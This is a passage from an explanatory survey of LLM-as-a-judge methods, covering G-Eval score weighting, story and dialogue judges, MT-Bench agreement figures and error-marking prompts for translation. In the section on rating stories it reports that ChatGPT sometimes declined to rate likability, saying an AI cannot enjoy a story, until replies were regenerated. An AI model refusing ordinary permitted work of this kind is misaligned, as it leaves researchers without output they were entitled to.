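The steps significantly improved grading on three criteria and significantly worsened it on fluency. On Topical-Chat, they made no significant difference on three criteria and worsened grading on groundedness. Chiang and Lee point out that the steps often just paraphrase the instructions above them. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) found no average benefit on SummEval from adding such steps to an already refined prompt, since the average Spearman correlation was 0.523 with or without them.

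Asking for reasons helped more, and both versions beat G-Eval's prompt on all four criteria. On coherence, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached a correlation of 0.635 when asked for an analysis, compared with 0.581 for GPT-4's released scores, calculated the same way. GPT-4 stayed ahead on the other three criteria. Asking for reasons also made the scores less sensitive to other changes in the prompt. When Chiang and Lee told the model to act as a professional human evaluator, the coherence correlation fell from 0.450 to 0.308 with G-Eval's prompt, but only from 0.557 to 0.526 with the prompt that asked for an explanation.

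Two of the results don't fit the idea that the reasoning itself improved the scores. The open question usually produced a bare number, as the "scores ONLY" form did, yet its numbers were better on three of the four criteria. And an explanation written after the score can't influence it. Chiang and Lee guess that a model asked to explain its rating picks one that is easier to defend. A more mundane explanation is that the words "scores ONLY" happened to shift this model's probabilities in an unhelpful way. Testing several other short endings on several models would help decide between them.

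### Later tests of weighting and reasoning

Later evidence is stronger for weighting than for the generated steps. In *G-EVAL*, weighting gave a small improvement on one dataset. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested it much more widely, on RewardBench and MT-Bench, where each example has a better and a worse answer to the same request. With GPT-4o and three small open models as judges, the weighted score picked the better answer more accurately than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

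Here are the accuracies on RewardBench when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, with a tie counting as half right:

| Judge | Explanation before the score | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | no | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | yes | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | no | 72.2% | 79.3% |

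Much of the gain came from ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely scores gave 17% of the pairs a tie, and the better answer had the higher weighted score in 72% of those. A finer scale could not replace weighting, because GPT-4o still tied 20% of the pairs when it could use any score from 1 to 99.

Asking for an explanation before the score made the weighted score less accurate for both models in the table, which seems to contradict Chiang and Lee. Wang and colleagues found that once a model has written an explanation, it puts nearly all the probability on one score, so weighting has little effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench averaged 0.10 without an explanation and 0.04 with one.

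The two studies also collected their explanations differently. Wang and colleagues generated one explanation per answer, using the most probable wording, and read the probabilities that followed it. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 replies at temperature 1, each with its own explanation, so the average still reflected the model's uncertainty over possible replies. This could explain why explanations helped in one study and hurt in the other, though the models and data also differed. If this is right, a developer who can generate only one reply per text may do better to skip the explanation and read the probabilities.

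The closest thing to a replication on the original data is *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, October 2026), which scored SummEval, Topical-Chat and several other collections with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. It used G-Eval's formula after rescaling the probabilities of the allowed scores to add up to 1. In most of the usable runs, the weighted score agreed with human ratings better than the most likely score did. *JudgeMoE* also tried five scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100, and each was the best for at least one combination of model and dataset. G-Eval's 1–5 scale is therefore a reasonable default, but a developer with some human ratings can do better by testing a few scales first.

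G-Eval remains in use on kinds of text that its developers never tested. *EvalSense* (2026) applies it to clinical notes that a model wrote from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, with open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families as judges. Other researchers have kept only parts of the method. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), 17 open models rated SummEval summaries from a prompt that defined the criterion and asked for a single number. The prompt had no generated steps, and the score came from one fixed reply instead of an average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Leaving out the steps probably made little difference, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that weighting would have improved many of these judges' agreement with human ratings. It would have needed almost no extra computation, since open models make their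 probabilities available.

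## Dialogue and open-ended answers: from rating replies to comparing assistants

The GEMBA and G-Eval papers tested LLM judges mainly on translations and news summaries, where a reference gives at least a rough idea of what a good output contains. A reference is much less helpful for a story or a chatbot's reply. In 2023, several teams tried LLM judges on these tasks. The first judges rated one text at a time, as GEMBA and G-Eval do. MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants from that June, had the judge choose between two answers instead.

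### Stories

In March 2023, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, tested ChatGPT on five collections of rated texts. They took GEMBA's 0–100 and stars prompts, added the name and definition of a criterion, and ran each prompt with and without a reference. One of the collections, OpenMEVA, contains stories that five models wrote from the same openings, with human ratings of overall quality. These are the Spearman correlations across stories with the same opening:

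| Metric | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 0–100 | 0.507 | 0.411 |
| ChatGPT, stars | 0.472 | 0.478 |
| Perplexity | 0.324 | – |
| BERTScore | – | 0.140 |
| ROUGE-1 | – | 0.014 |

ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with the reference, had almost no relation to the ratings. Showing ChatGPT the reference also made its scores worse with the 0–100 prompt, perhaps because ChatGPT marked down good stories whose plots differed from the reference.

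On RealSumm, a collection of news summaries, ROUGE-1 reached 0.498, while ChatGPT with the stars prompt and a reference reached 0.195. The raters had counted how many facts from the reference each summary contained, which strongly favours a metric that compares words with the reference. On NewsRoom, another collection, ChatGPT's best average was 0.504, compared with 0.650 for BARTScore, an older likelihood score. Wang and colleagues used the public ChatGPT website with its default settings, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

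Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, compared models with professionals. They hired three English teachers to rate 400 short stories. People had written half of the stories for an online forum, and GPT-2, a model from 2019, had written the other half from the same 200 prompts. Earlier research had found that crowd workers couldn't tell such stories apart, while teachers clearly preferred the human ones. Four models then got the same instructions and questions as the teachers. The table gives the average ratings from 1 to 5, with human stories first and GPT-2's second:

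| Rater | Grammaticality | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.29 / 3.19 | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.35 / 2.38 |
| ChatGPT | 3.83 / 2.98 | 3.55 / 2.48 | 2.44 / 1.59 | 3.29 / 2.02 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 4.40 / 4.02 |
| text-curie-001 | 3.19 / 3.23 | 2.82 / 2.82 | 2.85 / 2.86 | 3.06 / 3.01 |

ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 preferred the human stories on every criterion. The smaller text-curie-001 and the open model T0 had no clear preference. This matches GEMBA's finding that only the most capable models of the time could judge text.

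Chiang and Lee write that text-davinci-003 rated the human stories "much higher" than the generated ones, but its gaps were small. On likability, its gap was 0.15 points, while the teachers' was 1.19. ChatGPT's gaps were closer to the teachers', except on grammaticality, where its gap was four times theirs. One teacher who looked at a few of ChatGPT's explanations objected that it counted punctuation mistakes as grammar mistakes, which may partly explain the larger gap.

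An evaluator can prefer human stories on average and still rate individual stories unreliably. Within each group of 200 stories, the Kendall correlation between text-davinci-003's ratings and the teachers' average ratings was 0.38 to 0.43 for relevance but only 0.12 to 0.22 for the other criteria. The teachers also disagreed with each other. They agreed less than expected by chance on the likability of GPT-2's stories, so no judge could have matched them closely there.

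The model still rated human-written stories higher when the researchers changed the temperature or the instructions, for example by telling it that it was a human worker. Having one teacher rate 200 stories cost \$140, while text-davinci-003 rated them for less than \$5. ChatGPT sometimes declined to rate likability on the grounds that an AI can't enjoy a story, so the researchers regenerated the reply until they got a number. It also tended to give violent or rude stories low likability scores, probably as a side effect of its safety training.

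### Several criteria in one call

G-Eval sampled GPT-4 20 times for each criterion, so scoring one chatbot reply on four criteria took 80 outputs. *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) cut this to one. Its prompt first describes the output format, listing each criterion and its range of scores, and then gives the conversation, the reply and, if available, a reference. The model outputs all the scores at once, for example 3.0 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance. In most of their tests, Lin and Chen used Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and took the most probable token at each step.

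On the test data from DSTC10, an earlier contest for dialogue metrics, LLM-Eval without references had an average Spearman correlation of 0.378 with human ratings, while the best contest entry in the comparison had 0.310. On six other datasets, rated for overall quality or relevance, LLM-Eval averaged 0.470, compared with 0.328 for the best trained dialogue metric and 0.166 for BLEU.

References made no difference to that average, but they had large effects in opposite directions on individual datasets. With the 0–100 scale, adding a reference lowered the correlation from 0.618 to 0.459 on ConvAI2, a collection of small talk, and raised it from 0.418 to 0.499 on DSTC6. A reference can therefore make the judge's scores worse even when the judge is free to ignore it.

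The results also varied greatly between collections. For whole conversations, LLM-Eval had a correlation of about 0.71 on FED, well above GPTScore's 0.54, but only 0.17 to 0.19 on DSTC9. The choice of model also mattered. On two of the DSTC10 collections, the same prompt gave correlations of 0.384 with Claude, 0.350 with ChatGPT and 0.297 with text-davinci-003. Claude's correlation fell to 0.328 when its tokens were picked at random from the more probable ones, as one would expect from using a single random reply instead of the most probable one.

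The model generates each score with the previous ones in its context, so a poor score for content may lower the score for relevance. Lin and Chen did not compare their method with a separate call for each criterion, so it's unclear how much scoring all the criteria in one call reduces accuracy.

### Which criteria the judges could handle

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader test of dialogue judges. They tested 28 open models, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2, and added GPT-4 for part of the test. Six of their 12 collections contain single replies, called turns, and six contain whole conversations.

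Most of the collections lacked human ratings for some criteria, and the team filled the gaps with ratings from GPT-4. Only FED had human ratings of whole conversations. Using GPT-4's ratings as a reference probably inflates the scores of judges that resemble GPT-4. For the specificity of single replies, ChatGPT's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.578 with the reference ratings over all six collections, five of which used GPT-4's ratings. On the one collection with human ratings, the correlation was 0.408.

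The results on human ratings alone are therefore more informative. Tulu, in the table below, is an open model with 13 billion parameters:

| Text | Criterion | Tulu | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | Relevance | 0.544 | 0.576 | 0.704 |
| Single reply | Understandability | 0.324 | 0.424 | 0.558 |
| Single reply | Interestingness | 0.254 | 0.446 | 0.538 |
| Single reply | Specificity | 0.193 | 0.408 | 0.342 |
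| Single reply | Overall quality | 0.488 | 0.542 | 0.677 |
| Whole conversation | Coherence | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.760 |
| Whole conversation | Engagingness | 0.629 | 0.647 | 0.689 |
| Whole conversation | Informativeness | 0.584 | 0.570 | 0.620 |
| Whole conversation | Diversity | 0.414 | 0.551 | 0.534 |
| Whole conversation | Overall quality | 0.681 | 0.715 | 0.744 |

GPT-4 did best on relevance, coherence and overall quality, and worst on specificity and diversity. Its average was 0.564 for single replies and 0.669 for whole conversations. Tulu's were 0.361 and 0.595, so the small model was far behind on single replies but fairly close on conversations. Whole conversations may be easier to judge because they give the model more evidence, but all the conversation figures come from FED, and LLM-Eval's poor result on DSTC9 shows how much results can change with another collection.

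Averaging a model's scores for the separate criteria often predicted people's overall ratings better than asking the model for an overall score. For Chimera, another open model, averaging raised the correlation for whole conversations from 0.563 to 0.680. ChatGPT's correlation rose only from 0.707 to 0.709. Averaging adds little information when the scores are nearly identical, and Zhang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's scores for different criteria were very similar.

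### Deliberately damaged replies

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a judge notices any particular fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore damaged good replies and conversations in 14 ways and checked whether the score for the relevant criterion fell by more than a set threshold. These are some of the shares of cases in which it did:

| Damage | Criterion | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | Tulu | Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion |
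|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply substituted | relevance | 62.3% | 39.1% | 41.9% | 42.9% |
| Contradiction added to a reply | relevance | 52.9% | 10.2% | 52.3% | 52.9% |
| Repetition added to a reply | understandability | 12.7% | 13.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Order of the conversation shuffled | coherence | 44.0% | 53.5% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Speaker contradicts themselves | engagingness | 36.5% | 7.5% | 64.5% | 53.5% |

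ChatGPT had the highest average correlations of the 30 models in the main comparison, but it responded to less than a quarter of the damage on average. Some of these apparent failures are debatable, because a reply that contradicts the conversation can still be relevant to it, and a speaker who contradicts themselves may still be engaging. ChatGPT also missed most of the random replies, which is harder to excuse.

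The threshold also makes the comparison between models rough. It depends on how far the score falls, so a judge that gives every good reply 0.90 and every damaged one 0.85 would fail every time, even though it always scores the good reply higher. This may be one reason Baize, another open model, reacted to almost none of the damage. Counting how often the damaged text got the lower score would have been a useful second measure.

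### From scores to choices

While these teams were correlating ratings, developers of chat assistants wanted to know which of two assistants people would prefer. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a March blog post by a group of university researchers, introduced an open chatbot that had cost about \$300 to train. The post reported that Vicuna achieved more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. A footnote called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".

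A percentage of quality is hard to interpret. A chatbot that averages 7.2 out of 10 scores 90% as high as one that averages 8, but it might still lose almost every direct comparison. LMSYS also reported that Vicuna outperformed two other open models, LLaMA and Alpaca, in more than 90% of cases. This kind of claim is easier to check because people can read the same pairs of answers and say which they prefer.

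Some of the same researchers did this a few months later. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, maths, coding and roleplay. Each question has a follow-up. For example, the assistant first writes a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrites it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six assistants answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1, Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA.

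The judge receives a question and two answers, labelled A and B. Following the prompt, it writes a short comparison that considers qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, then chooses A, B or a tie. To reduce the effect of order, the judge compares each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and any other result counts as a tie. For the follow-up question, the judge receives both full conversations. In an earlier design that split them up, GPT-4 sometimes confused one assistant's first answer with the other's.

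The 58 human judges, mostly graduate students, answered the same kind of question. A second test used Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can ask two anonymous assistants a question and vote for the better answer. Zheng and colleagues sampled about 3,000 of the 30,000 votes from its first month.

### What 85% agreement leaves out

The best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on MT-Bench, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out every comparison in which either side chose a tie. With ties included, the figures for the first question were 66% and 63%. The vote counts make it possible to work out roughly what happened in all the comparisons:

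| Outcome | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both chose a tie | 12% | 9% |
| Only one chose a tie | 24% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

The 85% comes from the first and last rows alone, where 54 out of 64 is about 85%. Dropping the ties removes more than a third of the comparisons, probably including many of the closest ones. Still, GPT-4's pattern is very similar to a second person's, so the main result doesn't depend on how ties are treated.

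Dropping ties can make a weaker judge look much better, as the Chatbot Arena results demonstrate:

| Judge | Agreement with users, ties included | Comparisons left after dropping ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 1,944 of 3,066 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 1,567 of 3,061 | 83% |
| Claude 1 | 53% | 1,475 of 3,062 | 84% |

Excluding ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with users only 4 percentage points less often than GPT-4. But it often changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, and the program recorded those cases as ties. Across all comparisons, GPT-3.5 picked the same winner as the user about 42% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 55% of the time.

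GPT-4's slightly higher agreement also doesn't make it a better judge than a person. Suppose two thirds of people prefer answer A. Two people chosen at random agree 56% of the time (4/9 for both choosing A plus 1/9 for both choosing B). A judge that always chooses A agrees with a random person 67% of the time, just by holding the majority opinion. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this effect and also compare individuals with the majority of human votes. On the first question, people agreed with the majority 90% of the time without ties and 81% with them, compared with 85% and 67% for GPT-4. The comparison favours people because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, but it still suggests that a judge could do better than GPT-4.

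GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on which assistants were being compared, ranging from about 70% for assistants of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. MT-Bench's six assistants ranged from LLaMA, which often failed to follow instructions, to GPT-4. A developer comparing two versions of the same assistant should therefore expect agreement closer to 70% than to 85%.

When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included something people had missed, or fluent explanations may be persuasive even when they're wrong.

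### Agreement and correlation

Unlike the correlations in the studies of stories and dialogue, agreement needs no rating scale. It also avoids the problem with pooled scores, because every comparison is between answers to the same question. Like pairwise accuracy, it treats a narrow preference the same as an overwhelming one.

The numbers aren't comparable either, because the 85% is an agreement rate and G-Eval's score of about 0.5 on summaries is a correlation. Without ties, 85% agreement corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. If we include the one-sided ties and assume that GPT-4 and people chose them equally often, $\tau_b$ is about 0.59. That is still higher than GPT-4's Kendall correlation on SummEval, though chat assistants of very unequal quality are also easier to rank.

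The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as assistants are added. Six assistants make 15 pairs, but 20 make 190, and the judge has to see each pair twice for every question. Zheng and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 grade single answers from 1 to 10. When they converted these grades into preferences, agreement with people on the first question was again 85% without ties, but it was 60% with ties because many answers got the same grade. Although MT-Bench is the best-known test of pairwise judging, its final score uses single-answer grading, which needs fewer judgements, and averages GPT-4's grades over all 160 answers.

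Arena-Hard, a later test with 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, also compares answers directly but needs far fewer comparisons. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), GPT-4 compares each assistant's answer with one from a fixed opponent, an older or newer version of GPT-4. Adding an assistant therefore requires only one new set of comparisons.

According to *JudgeBench* (2024), Arena-Hard's judge also writes its own answer to the prompt before it compares the two assistants' answers. MT-Bench provides some evidence that this helps. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the normal prompt. When prompted to solve the problem first, it accepted a wrong answer in 6, sometimes because it had copied an assistant's mistake into its own solution. When it solved the problem in a separate call and was then given that solution as a reference, the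 failures fell to 3. So something like a reference is still useful for questions with one right answer, even if a model writes it.

Developers can also train a cheaper judge. Vicuna was almost useless as a judge at first. Depending on the prompt, 22.5% to 78.8% of its replies were in the wrong format. After training on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes, it agreed with users 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded and 56.8% when they were included. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several later judges of this kind, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus.

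### Open-ended answers in 2025

By 2025, the models were far better, but they still had trouble judging single answers. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on open-ended answers in ten languages. Sixteen systems answered the same 46 questions, which included requests for news articles and local idioms. People rated the answers from 1 to 7 on coherence, how well each answer followed the instructions, and naturalness, which was included because these questions call for native-sounding text. The model judges got the same rating instructions as the people.

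A second test used summaries of customer reviews, where the reviews were often in a different language from the summary. No team submitted a valid entry, so the organisers ran popular models themselves. The table gives pairwise accuracy for ranking systems. For single answers, it gives the share of pairs that the judge ordered, or tied, as people did:

| Judge | Open answers: systems | Open answers: single | Summaries: systems | Summaries: single |
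|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 56% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 57% | 91% | 51% |
| Command A | 93% | 57% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 91% | 57% | 89% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63% | 44% | 72% | 39% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 55% | 45% | 71% | 37% |

The best judges ranked systems almost as people did, even though most of the systems were rated about the same. Ten of the 16 had average human ratings between 5.87 and 6.13. A judge that ranked the six weaker systems correctly and guessed the order of the other ten would get about 81% of pairs right, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 got 95%.

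The results for single answers are much weaker, although 57% is a little further above guessing than it looks. Each comparison has three possible outcomes, so random choices would be right about a third of the time. But human scores on a seven-point scale are often tied, and a judge that called every pair a tie would get all of those right. The small models did poorly both on single answers and at ranking systems, and on open answers Mistral ranked systems about as accurately as a coin toss would.

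On each criterion, GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost all the summaries from between four and nine systems. It could still rank systems well, as GEMBA could when most of its scores were 95. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that some judges rank systems by properties of the text other than the criteria in the instructions. A developer checking whether a summary is faithful to the reviews therefore can't rely on a judge's faithfulness score just because the judge ranks systems accurately.

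The third test used translations. GPT-4.1 again did best, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.83 for systems and a tie-calibrated accuracy of 0.49 for segments. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.82 for systems but only 0.36 for segments, so comparing the two judges on system rankings alone would have shown almost no difference.

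## From a single score to marked errors in translation

A developer can't tell from a score of 85 which words in a translation are wrong, and can check the score only by judging the translation again. The score may not even help in choosing between two translations, since LLM judges often give both the same number. Models other than GPT do this too. Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Errors*, gave one of GEMBA's prompts to Google's PaLM and PaLM 2 models, which almost always answered with one of a few numbers, such as 0, 50, 90 or 95. Adding sample ratings to the prompt didn't help. PaLM 2 never answered 79 without examples, but after a single example with a score of 79, that number dominated its answers.

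MQM avoids these problems by having human raters mark errors and then calculating the score from those errors. In 2023, three methods applied the same idea to language models: Error Analysis Prompting in March, AutoMQM in August and GEMBA-MQM in October.

### One sentence, from errors to score

Lu and colleagues give an example from the 2022 contest data. A Chinese speaker politely asks about an order, and the human reference is "May I ask what the status of the order is now?" One system wrote "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" It had translated the Chinese politeness formula word for word, so the speaker seems to be telling the other person to ask something. The human annotation contains two errors:

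| Marked words | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please ask" | accuracy (mistranslation) | major | 5 |
| "situation" | style (awkward) | minor | 1 |

The MQM penalty is therefore 6 points. A reader who finds "situation" acceptable can see where to disagree and subtract 1 point. The penalty depends heavily on severity. A model that missed "situation" would still arrive at 5 points, but one that marked both errors as minor would arrive at 2.

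### The three prompts

In Error Analysis Prompting, the model first sees one worked example: a source, a reference, a translation and a numbered list of the translation's major and minor errors. It then lists the errors in a new translation in the same format. A second request has it count them, and the program computes the score:

$$\text{score} = -(w \times \text{major errors} + \text{minor errors})$$

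In the first version of the method, ChatGPT calculated the score itself, but it sometimes failed to deduct points for an error it had just listed, or miscalculated the total.

Lu and colleagues used the weight $w$ that worked best for each model: 6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10 for the open models Llama 2 and Mixtral. The sentence about the order would score −7 with a weight of 6 and −11 with a weight of 10. Weights above 5 worked about equally well, but accuracy fell considerably with weights below 3. Extra weight for major errors wouldn't have helped if the models had assigned severities at random, so their severity labels must contain real information.

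AutoMQM needs only one request. The prompt contains an instruction to identify major and minor errors, a few translations with experts' error marks, and the translation to judge. For each error, the model quotes the incorrect words and gives the severity and category, and the program applies the standard MQM weights. Without examples, the answers were uninformative or hard for a program to read. Fernandes and colleagues took the examples from the 2021 contest, always in the same language pair as the translation to judge. They rejected sets that had fewer than three errors, only one category of error, or a lopsided mix of major and minor errors. Adding examples improved results up to about four, after which they levelled off.

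AutoMQM needed expert marks for each language pair, so Fernandes and colleagues could test it only on English to German and Chinese to English. Kocmi and Federmann removed this restriction in GEMBA-MQM by showing GPT-4 the same three examples for every language pair. One example is a German translation that ends with the English word "involvement", which the sample answer lists as a major mistranslation. GPT-4 gets the source and the translation but no reference, and labels each error critical, major or minor. The weights are 25, 5 and 1.

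### What marking errors gained

These are the system-level pairwise accuracies on the 2022 contest data, for the same model asked for a score and asked for errors:

| Model | Method | Reference | Score prompt | Error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Error Analysis | yes | 74.1% | 85.4% |
| Mixtral | Error Analysis | yes | 69.7% | 84.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Error Analysis | yes | 86.5% | 91.2% |
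| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Error Analysis | no | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GEMBA-MQM | no | 86.9% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 | GEMBA-MQM | no | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | AutoMQM | yes | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | AutoMQM | no | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | AutoMQM | yes | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | AutoMQM | no | 80.5% | 83.4% |

The PaLM 2 rows cover two language directions and the others cover three. The open models improved most, probably because they had been so bad at giving a bare score. When marking errors, GPT-4 ranked 5 more pairs of systems correctly out of 274, and the larger PaLM 2 model, Unicorn, ranked 2 more correctly out of 169 with a reference. The smaller one, Bison, ranked 4 fewer correctly with a reference and 6 more without. Differences this small could easily come from chance, so system rankings can't justify marking errors with a capable model.

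Marking errors works somewhat better than giving a single score when grading individual translations. With a reference, Error Analysis Prompting raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's Pearson correlation with the expert ratings from 0.29 to 0.40 for English to German and from 0.25 to 0.42 for Chinese to English. AutoMQM raised Unicorn's correlations for the same language pairs from 0.40 to 0.43 and from 0.35 to 0.44, respectively. It also produced a much wider range of scores, distributed more like the experts' scores. But the learned metric MetricX XXL still had much higher correlations than either method, at 0.55 and 0.58.

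Tie-calibrated accuracy, which gives credit for correct ties, improved less. For English to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 55.2% to 56.7%, while Mixtral fell from 54.8% to 53.8%, barely above the 53.4% that calling every pair a tie would score. Lu and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on 600 Chinese-English translations, and its Kendall correlation rose only from 0.449 to 0.460.

AutoMQM's figures are probably slightly inflated. Fernandes and colleagues tried 100 sets of examples of each size and reported the results from the best ones, apparently chosen on the test data. With Bison, most sets came within 0.05 of the best Pearson correlation. Unicorn's gain for English to German was only 0.03, so a developer with an ordinary set of examples might have seen no gain.

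### A fault that a bare score would have hidden

The first version of GEMBA-MQM's prompt included MQM's category for local conventions, such as the format of dates and currencies. Kocmi and Federmann tried this prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo on Microsoft's internal test data, which pairs 15 languages with English, and 32% of the errors the model marked were in this category. For example, it marked the currency as an error in "Admission to the monument is 16.50 Euros", a correct translation of a Czech sentence, perhaps because Czechs don't pay in euros.

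Kocmi and Federmann removed the category. About half of its marks moved to other categories and the rest disappeared. For Czech and German, pairwise accuracy on the internal data rose from 81.3% to 83.0%, but over all 15 languages it fell from 78.6% to 78.4%, and on the 2022 contest data it fell from 89.8% to 86.5%. They kept the category out anyway because the model was plainly misusing it, which they could see only by reading the marks.

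### Errors first, then an overall score

GEMBA-ESA follows the newer human protocol, ESA. The model marks the errors first and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100, with no formula connecting the two. The model can therefore take the length of the text into account, which MQM's penalties don't do, but once again nobody can recompute the final score.

For its error-detection task, WMT (2026) instead uses a fixed rule to convert errors to the ESA scale. A translation starts at 100 and loses 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of 0. The question about the order would get 87.5, which seems generous for a translation that begins with the wrong question.

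In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) had models give, in one answer, a list of the errors in a translation, a suggested correction for each, a corrected version of the whole translation and a score from 0 to 100. They focused mainly on open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so that a translation company wouldn't have to send confidential texts to an outside provider.

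### How accurately models mark errors

In the AutoMQM tests, PaLM 2 found more than half of the words that belonged to major errors. A specialised model trained on expert marks found 25% for English to German and 18% for Chinese to English. However, PaLM 2 Unicorn marked far too many words, about five per error compared with the experts' two.

The 2025 WMT contest had a separate task for marking errors. Its main measure combines precision, the share of the marked characters that a human annotator also marked, with recall, the share of the human's marked characters that the model found:

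$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Characters marked with the wrong severity get half credit. Suppose a model marks "Please ask" and "order situation" in the example sentence as minor errors. It has marked 25 characters, including all 19 that the human marked. The 10 characters of "Please ask" get 5 points and the 9 of "situation" get 9, so precision is 14/25, recall is 14/19 and $F_1$ is 0.64. The MQM penalty would be 2 instead of 6, even though $F_1$ looks respectable.

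No entry came anywhere near 0.64. Lavie and colleagues compared the entries with one human annotator, and for 14 of the 16 language pairs they could do the same with a second annotator. These are the averages over those 14 pairs, in percent:

| Annotator | Precision | Recall | $F_1$, all text pooled | $F_1$, averaged over segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 39 | 41 | 40.0 | 67.5 |
| GemSpanEval | 29 | 10 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
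| xCOMET-XXL | 22 | 12 | 11.9 | 16.0 |
| AIP | 10 | 18 | 11.7 | 30.9 |
| AutoLQA | 15 | 10 | 8.6 | 15.9 |

(Lavie and colleagues print human averages of 47.5 and 71.6, but those match their results for the individual language pairs only if the two pairs without a second annotator count as 100.)

AIP is the only entry in the table that used prompting alone. It instructed OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to put tags around the smallest piece of text that was wrong and to mark only errors they were confident about. It did much better when each segment counted equally, probably because it left more of the good segments unmarked. AutoLQA is a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on translation errors, and xCOMET-XXL is a learned metric that both marks errors and gives a score.

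Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built GemSpanEval by training Google's open model Gemma 3 on five years of experts' MQM marks. If a model quotes a wrong word that occurs several times in the translation, readers can't tell which occurrence it means. In the 2024 English-German data, 21% of the experts' marks were on text that occurred more than once. GemSpanEval therefore adds neighbouring words to the quotation until it matches only one place.

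People disagree a lot about which words to mark, but models still do much worse. The human average can be misleading because agreement varies widely between language pairs. The two annotators had an $F_1$ of 93% for English to Maasai, where they often marked the whole segment as wrong, and only 12% for English to Japanese. The median across language pairs was 34% for the second human and 10% for GemSpanEval.

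Newer models have narrowed the gap only slightly. Guttmann and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and several open models on three of the same language pairs. The table gives the pooled $F_1$ in percent:

| Annotator | Czech-German | English-Italian | English-Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 35.0 | 30.6 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.2 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| AIP, from the 2025 contest | 15.1 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
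| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 10.4 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | 10.0 | 7.3 | 3.4 |

Qwen3-VL listed 44,099 errors in 4,620 Czech-German translations, an average of more than nine per translation. Half of them either quoted words that weren't in the translation or repeated an error under another severity, and a simple program could remove these. Only 7% of the errors Gemini 3 Flash listed had either problem.

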